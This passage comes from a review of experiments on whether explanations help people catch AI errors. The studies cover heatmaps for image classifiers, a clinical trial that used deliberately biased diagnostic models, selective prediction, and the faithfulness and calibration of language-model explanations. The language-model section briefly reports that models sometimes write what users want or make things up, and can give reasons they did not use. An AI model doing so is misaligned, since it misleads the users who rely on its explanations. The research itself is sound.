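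On ImageNet, people with similar examples did significantly better than those with Grad-CAM or the salient-object map. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another, even though the salient-object map contained no information about the classifier. A heatmap usually marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. The examples let people compare the picture with others. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for instance, the examples showed birds with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture didn't have.

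On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate when they saw similar examples or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps than when they saw only the score. The examples often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the dog in the picture, which made a wrong label seem plausible. The heatmaps marked part of the dog's body without identifying a feature that distinguished the breed. With either display, people accepted more right labels but also more wrong ones, the same over-reliance that one-sided explanations had produced with beer reviews.

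These averages depend heavily on the mix of pictures. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have been right 67% of the time, more often than any of the dog groups. This mix puts displays that make people more accepting at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered pictures in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. In that estimate, similar examples gave the highest accuracy on dogs, 82.9%, mainly because 71% of the dog pictures have a right label with a high score. People shown examples accepted 97.5% of these labels, compared with 86.7% for people shown only the score. But the examples were among the worst displays for catching errors on dogs, as the last column of the table shows.

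Under the same natural proportions, people with heatmaps still did worse on dogs than an automatic rule that accepted every label with a score of at least 0.5. The rule was right 81.1% of the time. On ImageNet, people with heatmaps beat a similar rule by about 6 to 8 percentage points, but people who saw only the score already achieved about half of that gain.

The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who saw similar examples were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time. The groups are too small to be conclusive, but the result doesn't support the idea that Grad-CAM works better for people who understand it. Some of the supposed mistakes may not be mistakes. When people given similar examples misjudged medium-difficulty ImageNet pictures with wrong labels, the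 official label was debatable in about 63% of cases.

### Where the evidence is and what it is

The dog results fit a distinction that Colin and colleagues draw between where a classifier's evidence is and what that evidence is. A heatmap shows which part of the picture the classifier used, but not whether it used that part's shape, colour, texture or some other feature.

Viewers can sometimes work out for themselves what a heatmap leaves out, as they did with the snow behind the wolves. But heatmaps of kit foxes and red foxes, which look similar, did not help them.

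Heatmaps can also help when the evidence is less obvious than snow. In a third experiment, Colin and colleagues asked 240 people to predict how a classifier would sort leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by overall shape. In the last of three rounds, people who had studied no heatmaps predicted 78.6% of the outputs correctly, compared with 86.3% for those who had studied heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture. Plain gradients also helped significantly over the whole experiment, although they had been among the least useful methods for wolves and huskies. Fine-grained maps may be better at showing veins and leaf edges than a patch of snow.

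Colin and colleagues considered three reasons why heatmaps failed on the foxes. An automatic measure of visual similarity supported one of them, that the marked areas looked too similar in the two classes. Heatmaps were less useful where the marked areas were more alike. The other two possible reasons were that the heatmaps reflected the classifier's behaviour poorly or were too complicated to read. Neither fitted, because the fox heatmaps were no worse on these measures than the useful ones. The pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from three sets of pictures.

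An earlier experiment found a similar limit. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph, after looking at 12 similar photographs with the network's results. People who also saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045). The heatmaps drew attention to the features they marked, but gave people only limited help in predicting the network's output.

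One of the researchers' illustrations shows why. The network correctly found a train in one photograph, and the heatmap marked the rails beneath it. In another photograph, which had no train, the heatmap marked lines that looked like rails. A viewer who compares the two can guess that the network associates rails with trains. Someone who sees only the second heatmap has to work out why the lines affected the prediction, and can do so only because rails are familiar.

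Concept-based explanations are meant to supply what heatmaps leave out. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) presents CRAFT, a method that extracts the visual concepts a network uses and estimates how much each one matters. For a dog-breed classifier, it might show that the network relied on pointed ears. That would help a developer, but a user would still have to know which breeds have pointed ears.

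### Visible and recognisable

Two conditions explain much of the difference between these experiments. The evidence for or against the prediction must be visible at the marked spot, and the user must be able to recognise it.

| Task | Is the evidence visible at the marked spot? | Can the user recognise it? | Effect of heatmaps on catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Yes, as a difference from a faultless board | Yes, with the reference photograph | More errors caught |
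| Lung lesions | Sometimes, as a shadow | Only with a difficult diagnosis | No improvement |
| Everyday objects | Usually, but the map marks most of the object | Usually, even without the map | Almost none |
| Dog breeds | Often, as a small difference in build or coat | Rarely, without knowledge of breeds | None with Grad-CAM, harm with Extremal Perturbation |

The third row shows that meeting both conditions isn't quite enough. Most people can already tell a teapot from a kettle, so a heatmap over the whole object saves them no effort. A heatmap of a circuit board does save effort, because the board has many small parts to search.

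This comparison has the same weakness as Fok and Weld's account of verification, because it sorts the tasks after the results are known. The experiments also differ in other ways. The factory heatmaps measured deviation from a normal board, whereas the others explained a classifier trained on labelled pictures. Most of the people who judged dogs were not experts, but untrained people did well on the circuit boards, which suggests that expertise alone doesn't explain the gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, found both positive and negative effects of explanations and displays of uncertainty. A heatmap can also mark the wrong place, and researchers have used deliberately biased models to test this risk with hospital clinicians.

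A better test would change one condition at a time. Researchers could give factory workers the same heatmaps without the reference photograph. If recognition matters as much as it seems to, the heatmaps should then help much less. Researchers could also give people judging dog breeds a guide to each breed's ears, coat and build, and see whether the same heatmaps then help them reject wrong labels.

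## A hospital trial with deliberately biased models

The factory heatmaps worked because they marked likely defects. Suppose a model predicts heart failure and its heatmap marks the patient's body fat. A doctor who notices this has good reason to distrust the prediction, and regulators have hoped that explanations would protect patients from flawed models in this way. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They expected biased models to make clinicians less accurate and heatmaps to restore some of the lost accuracy.

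### Three built-in biases

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey of nine *vignettes*, or short case descriptions. The vignettes described patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot meet the body's needs, and gave their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Clinicians judged separately how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways, had caused the problem. Each vignette therefore produced three answers that could be right or wrong.

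The first two vignettes included no model predictions and measured the clinicians' baseline accuracy. The next six showed a model's score from 0 to 100 for each condition. Three used a standard model and three used a biased one. The last vignette gave advice from a fictional colleague instead. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the scores and 231 to see the scores alone, and did not tell participants which kind of model they were seeing.

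Each clinician encountered one of three biases, which the trial's registration describes, as reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*:

- The first model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more.
- The second always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.
- The third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

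The figures for the other two conditions still came from the standard model, so most of what a clinician saw on a screen with a biased figure was sound.

The heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM and appeared only when the figure was above 50. For one patient with pneumonia, the standard model's map covered part of the lung. The biased pneumonia model's map, pictured in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, covered the collarbones, chest bones and spine. The researchers had trained this model to predict age, which shows in bone density, and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the map for the heart failure bias marked fat tissue.

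### How much the heatmaps helped

The accuracies in the table come from *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The changes and intervals come from the trial's published summary.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
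| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, about a fifth of the 11.3 points lost to the bias. This difference was not significant, and its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Heatmaps are therefore very unlikely to have made up the whole loss, but they could still have been useful, since a gain of 7.2 points would recover nearly two thirds of it. In an interview in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, Jabbour described the result as "seemingly no effect", which goes a little further than the interval allows.

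Adding heatmaps to the standard model was associated with a further gain of 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance.

According to The Hospitalist, clinicians lost accuracy mainly because they diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have. This is to be expected, since each bias could only raise the model's figure. The average may also understate how far clinicians followed the biased figure, because the registration defines accuracy over all three diagnoses and the model was biased on only one. If the published results use this definition, and clinicians did as well as usual on the other two diagnoses, their accuracy on the biased one must have fallen from 73% to about 39%.

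### Why the misplaced heatmaps did not put clinicians off

The researchers had meant the flaw to be obvious. Jabbour said in the same interview that the biased model's heatmaps highlighted only areas unrelated to the condition, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. The wolf experiment gave reason to expect this, since nearly every student in it had spotted the snow.

But those students had studied machine learning, and the researchers had asked them how the classifier worked. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient, and AuntMinnie reports that two thirds of them didn't know a model could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. In the experiments with dog classifiers, too, people who weren't warned about spurious cues rarely rejected a flawed model.

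To use such a heatmap, a clinician has to realise that colour over the spine means the model used the spine, and then conclude that the spine is no evidence of pneumonia. Any of the clinicians could draw that conclusion, but the first step is less obvious. A clinician might think the colour marks where the model suspects disease. Grad-CAM maps are also coarse, and the ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a clinician could mistake a patch in the wrong place for a slightly inaccurate patch in the right one.

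Two of the biases were also partly plausible on medical grounds, since pneumonia is more common in old people and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. A clinician who worked out that the model was relying on age might have thought this reasonable, without realising that the model was relying on nothing else. The X-ray filter bias had no such medical rationale. If heatmaps helped more against that bias than against the other two, that would support this explanation.

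Clinicians who recognised from the heatmap that the model was biased still had to rely on their unaided judgement, which was right 73% of the time. So even a perfect heatmap could not have raised accuracy with the biased model much above 73%.

### From a survey to a hospital ward

Participants were not treating real patients and faced no consequences for being wrong. They were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were not radiologists, who might have learned more from the heatmaps.

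Some of these differences made the trial easier than clinical practice. Real spurious cues are rarely as obvious as a heatmap highlighting the spine, and clinicians answering a survey at home have more time than those on a night shift. *JAMA*'s accompanying editorial warned that time pressure would probably make over-reliance worse, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of the ethical debate, reports the same worry about clinicians who treat a model as an authority. Other differences made the trial harder, since a doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague who has never seen the model's output.

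The loss of 11.3 points also doesn't predict what would happen in a hospital, because the researchers decided how often the model would mislead people and how badly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with the same limitation. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These experiments show that wrong predictions can mislead professionals and that experience protects them only partly, but how often this happens in practice depends on the model.

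Results in real use can also differ because doctors ignore the model. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026). Only one of the more rigorous studies tested a model during live care. In that study, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps but did not change their diagnoses, although the model was very accurate. A model can also behave differently outside a survey. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scan, and its advice did not improve decisions about biopsies (69.8% correct before, 69.2% after).

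### Hiding the predictions that are likely to be wrong

If clinicians can't spot a bad prediction, the system could withhold it. This is called *selective prediction*. Its supporters usually test it in simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides exactly as if there were no model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), the Michigan group examined that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine states. They used the same three conditions and asked which treatments the clinicians would give: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

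Each clinician judged three patients without a model and six with one. Three of those six had at least one prediction that the system had flagged as potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each potentially harmful prediction. These clinicians first had to confirm that the message was not a judgment about the patient.

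The researchers used the correct diagnoses, not the model's uncertainty, to choose which predictions the system withheld. It withheld every wrong prediction and also a few right ones, about 11% of the total, because a real system would make mistakes. The table covers only decisions about the conditions the system had picked out.

| | No model | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
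|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated despite having the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed the unnecessary treatment they had caused, but did not help patients who went without treatment they needed. When the model wrongly rated pneumonia as unlikely, clinicians left about the same share of patients with pneumonia untreated whether they saw the prediction or only the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians who saw the message did not treat fewer healthy patients than they did without a model, which counts against Jabbour and colleagues' suggestion that they may have taken it to mean that the model had found nothing.

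The increase in missed treatment was significant. The overall recovery from 50% to 55% is less certain, because the researchers compared each group with the baseline but not with each other. In an exploratory analysis, withholding raised missed treatment by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with AI could explain the difference, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people. Withholding a system's mistaken predictions does not necessarily make it safe, because in acute respiratory failure, leaving a patient untreated may be worse than treating one unnecessarily.

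A real system would not have the correct diagnoses, so it would usually rely on the score instead. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, 2026) found that, on data from intensive care, models gave low scores to some correct predictions and high scores to some wrong ones, particularly for rarer conditions, and that withholding the uncertain predictions could make performance substantially worse. The biased models in the 2023 trial always gave a high likelihood to the patients they were wrong about, so a system that used scores would have shown all of those wrong predictions and perhaps withheld some correct ones.

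### Neurosurgeons and brain scans

In a review by Ud Din and colleagues, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions directly reported a benefit. But most studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The heatmap added about seven correct readings out of 875, which was not statistically significant. Yet the reviewers list the study among those in which explanations improved decisions, because they count the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, most of which came from adding the prediction.

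Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies where explanations made matters worse, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that had deliberately been made wrong. Both successful designs went beyond an ordinary explanation. One deliberately slowed clinicians down, and the other presented opposing arguments, as in a court case.

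Separating right from wrong predictions matters just as much when the explanation comes with a plain verdict. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays were shown an AI's verdict and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a drop of 9.6 points for students.

### False explanations for insulin doses

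In the Michigan trial, the biased model's explanation was accurate but its prediction was wrong. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried something like the reverse in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their model recommends an insulin dose for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, so its output is a number rather than a class. Its explanation lists the ten most important factors, including pairs of factors that act together, and gives each a value from an extension of the Shapley method.

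Eight clinicians in China chose doses for 40 patients, and a panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses. Without help, the clinicians missed the reference by 1.14 units on average. The average error fell to 1.01 units when they saw the model's dose and to 0.89 when they also saw its explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant, but the clinicians' confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

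For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanation so that one factor's contribution appeared beside another factor's name. Experts checked that the result made no medical sense, but nobody warned the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for the four junior clinicians. So the clinicians did read the explanations, which might have seemed doubtful from the Michigan results alone. The researchers measured benefit with a figure that combines accuracy and confidence, so it could have fallen because the clinicians chose worse doses or because the nonsensical explanations made them less sure of good ones. Eight clinicians and ten cases are too few to tell which.

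The researchers' method of making the genuine explanations sensible raises a different problem. After specialists reviewed early versions, the team added medical rules to the calculation that produces the explanation. One patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which is medically backwards. After the team added a rule, the explanation showed it raising the dose, even though the model that recommended the dose had not changed.

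The rule may have corrected an error in the estimate, but if the model really had used the information backwards, the new explanation would have hidden the fault. A similar rule applied to the biased pneumonia model would have moved the heatmap's colour from the spine to the lungs. Clinicians would probably have preferred that heatmap, but it would have removed their only clue that the model was biased.

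### Sleep scorers who did better with explanations

Professionals who score sleep recordings mark *arousals*, brief disturbances in the brain's activity that help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight of these professionals work with a model that suggests where arousals begin. In some sessions they saw only the suggestions, while in others they also saw the model's score at every moment, the threshold above which it makes a suggestion, and a feature attribution marking the signals that had counted most. They received the model's help either from the start or as a check after scoring the recording alone.

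When the help came as a later check, the fuller display improved the scorers' performance by a median of about 30% over suggestions alone. This is one of the clearest successes for explanations among professionals. A plausible reason is that scorers could see which suggestions had barely crossed the model's threshold, and so could quickly decide which to doubt. The developers had set the threshold low so that the model would miss few arousals, which led to many false alarms. In one recording, 133 of the model's 331 suggestions were wrong by the reference labels.

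If that is the reason, the benefit came from the scores rather than the attributions, but the study can't separate their effects because they always appeared together. The scorers also used the fuller display on one patient's recording and the plain one on another's, so part of the difference may come from the recordings. Finally, the study measured performance as agreement with the labels that the model had learned from. Professionals often disagree about arousals (the eight scorers and the original labels agreed only slightly more than chance), so someone who accepted more of the model's judgements could score better without being more correct in any other sense.

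The fuller display took more time. Scoring was faster with help from the start, and most scorers preferred it that way. Seven of the eight scorers said they would use the system with little or no change.

### What regulators expect of the clinician

According to the University of Michigan, US Food and Drug Administration guidance at the time of the Michigan trial called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review the reasoning. Since 2016, US law has also exempted some decision-support software from medical-device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. Axios reported that a rule announced in December 2023 concerned developers' disclosures about how they had trained such tools. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the people overseeing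 a high-risk system should be able to interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance and override it when necessary.

These provisions rely on the clinician to catch a model's errors, as the "final filter" described by AHRQ, a US agency for research on healthcare quality. The Michigan trial is the most direct test of whether a heatmap helps clinicians do this, and they let most of the errors through. Information about a model's training might have helped them more. If they had known that the pneumonia model had learned to predict age, they would have had reason to distrust it without a heatmap.

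Jabbour recommends looking for biased behaviour before a model reaches the hospital. The same heatmaps could be more useful at that stage, because a developer who compares many X-rays would notice that the spine is repeatedly highlighted.

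## Language models that give reasons with their answers

The clinicians in the Michigan trial had to guess what a patch of colour over the spine meant. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can give its reasons in sentences. It produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every token that could come next. It acts as a classifier when a user asks it to pick one of four answers or judge whether a claim is true, and it generates an explanation the same way it generates the answer.

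### Reasons the model may not have used

LIME and SHAP run the classifier on altered inputs and measure how the output changes. A language model's written explanation usually involves no such measurement. The model generates sentences that fit the question and the answer, and it can do this fluently even when the answer is wrong.

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility and usefulness. An explanation is plausible if people find it clear and coherent, and useful if it helps them reach their goal. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can make users more confident in an answer than they should be.

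*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that models explain their own answers faithfully. A model is unlikely to have examined its own computation, and asking for an explanation can change the answer. Models also sometimes write what the user seems to want, or make things up.

One way to test faithfulness, which *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes, is to insert a detail into the input and check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. Suppose that in 100 such tests the detail changes the answer 20 times, and that the explanation mentions it in 12 of those 20 cases and in 24 of the other 80. The correlation between the two is then

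(12 × 56 − 8 × 24) / √(20 × 80 × 36 × 64) = 0.25.

A value of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned the detail exactly when it mattered, and 0 would mean that whether they mentioned it was unrelated to whether it mattered. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that a model writes about itself, so such figures need some caution.

There is also evidence that these explanations contain some information about how a language model decides. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a language model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and, for the best models, corrected about a third of the wrong ones.

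Even when an explanation is faithful, the user still has to judge whether its reasons are good. It may also give only reasons that support the model's answer, as the explanations in the 2021 law school test experiment did. A language model can now write such explanations for any case within seconds.

### Computed and stated probabilities

A language model can provide a computed probability or a stated one. If the answer is a single token, such as "B", the computed probability comes from softmax, as in an image classifier. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The stated probability is a number that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

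The confidence a model states can differ from the probability it computes for the same answer, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can be well calibrated in one and poorly calibrated in the other. Users mostly see the stated figure because many commercial services don't reveal the computed one.

How good are the stated figures? ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-choice questions. Some required careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some concerned facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the *Brier score*, the average of

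(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would expect a score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so this result is less bad than it sounds. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. A perfectly calibrated model's expected score is never worse than that, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models tested, was clearly miscalibrated at 0.367.

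Kim and Kang compared stated and computed probabilities for the same answers, using five small open models and four sets of questions. Neither kind was well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.43 for stated probabilities and 0.31 for computed ones. But the computed probabilities depended heavily on the text in front of the answer. They averaged 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Using the original prompt instead of the bare question also raised the chance that a right answer had a higher computed probability than a wrong one from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for stated probabilities. The choice of text reversed which kind of probability was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

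The difference in calibration between stated and computed probabilities also depends on the language of the question. Across seven models, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found a calibration error of 0.56 for stated probabilities and 0.43 for computed ones on a test in African languages, while in English the two errors were about equal.

### Visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how people respond to written reasons and to probabilities. They began with visual puzzles in which the solver chooses the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight candidates.

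In the first study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and written explanations for half of the study, and DCNet, an image network for such puzzles, supplied answers and heatmaps for the other half. The table combines the results from both halves.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
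|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the prediction, but only the explanation made them more confident (p = .010), and it did not improve their accuracy further. The rise in confidence was small, and some of it may come from thinking about the puzzle again, since nobody looked at it a third time without an explanation.

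In the second study, 100 people in five groups attempted ten puzzles each. The researchers chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People without help solved 24.6%. The other four groups saw the AI's prediction, either alone or with written reasons, a heatmap or the probabilities of all eight candidate answers. These groups solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

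When a prediction was wrong, people rejected it and found the right answer 16.2% of the time with written reasons and 37.5% of the time with probabilities. Each group had 20 people, who each saw four wrong predictions, so these figures correspond to 13 and 30 cases out of 80. Despite this difference, the test across all four kinds of help was not statistically significant (p = .055).

The comparison also has a flaw that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The group with written reasons saw Claude's mistakes, while the group with probabilities saw DCNet's, and the researchers chose each group's puzzles separately. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to correct. The researchers had not calibrated the probabilities, but if the probabilities did help, one likely reason is that they showed which candidate came second, so a doubtful user knew where to look next.

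Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the computer had accepted DCNet's answer whenever DCNet's top two probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. This rule would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles, whereas the same participants solved 60.5% when they decided for themselves. The rule gained by following 95.0% of the right predictions, compared with the participants' 75.8%, although it would have corrected fewer of the wrong ones (31.2% instead of 37.5%).

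### Law school questions

The same researchers then gave 80 people ten questions each from the law school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six of the ten. Here the written reasons did best by a wide margin.

| Task and help | Right predictions followed | Recovery from wrong predictions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, written reasons | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
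| Law, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law, ChatGPT-5's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law, human-written reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Law, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's reasons followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time, and they were significantly more accurate than every other group. Their advantage in correcting wrong answers is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for it as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. Even this group corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers.

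The content of the reasons may explain the result. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on how each of the four options related to the argument in the question, rather than a paragraph defending one choice. Participants could compare the four comments with each other and with a text that contained everything needed to answer.

The source of the probabilities also differed between the two tasks. The researchers computed them from DCNet's outputs for the puzzles, but ChatGPT-5 stated its own for the law questions. According to an earlier version of the paper, ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right. Such probabilities can't help anyone find errors. The poor result for probabilities on the law questions may therefore be due to these particular probabilities rather than to anything about verbal reasoning.

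That earlier version presented the findings as a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations raise people's confidence and reliance without improving their decisions. It explained the law result by arguing that words suit a verbal task, while a puzzle solver has to translate sentences back into shapes. It also promoted the automatic rule as a promising alternative. The version of November 2026 drops the paradox, concludes that different tasks need different kinds of help, and treats the rule only as a benchmark. This fits the results better, since the most persuasive display on the law questions was also the most useful. But the two tasks also differed in the model, the explanations and the kind of probability, so the studies can't show which difference mattered.

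### Persuasive text with nothing to check

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively an LLM's explanations were written. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone in the 1994 census had a high income or whether a school student would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of them saw only these. The rest also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared on screen word by word.

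Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = 0.44), but reliance did. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). Reliance levelled off or fell with the most persuasive text, perhaps because people found the exaggeration unconvincing. The researchers had expected that text to have the strongest effect.

A later, exploratory analysis divided the decisions by whether the model was right. When people saw only the prediction, they followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so a large part of the extra reliance was over-reliance. This happened even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision.

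Readers could check very little in these explanations. They could confirm from the table that a student studied five to ten hours a week, but not that the student would pass. The model presented known facts as reasons for a definite prediction, and it could do so just as easily when the prediction was wrong.

### Reasoning steps for radiologists

A chain of reasoning about a medical image gives a radiologist more to check, because they can look in the image for each finding it describes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. These were a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and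 step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning steps were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw little more than the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The next table gives less clear evidence of this. Its ranges cover cases where the model's explanation was correct and cases where it was not.

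| Output | Model's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Reasoning steps | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses with the reasoning steps than with the list of five diagnoses, but about as many as with a diagnosis alone. The steps seem mainly to have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 also got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could by itself raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five percentage points.

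The researchers tried to separate the two effects. The steps kept their advantage after statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but they had no significant effect when all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where help made the most difference. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists, so the experiment is weak evidence that anyone improved on GPT-4 by checking its answers.

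The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. The researchers suggest that a list of five options can seem complete. In the law school questions, one of the four options was always correct, so comments on all four were certain to include the right answer, but GPT-4's list lacked the correct diagnosis in a fifth of the cases.

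### Clues in a quiz question

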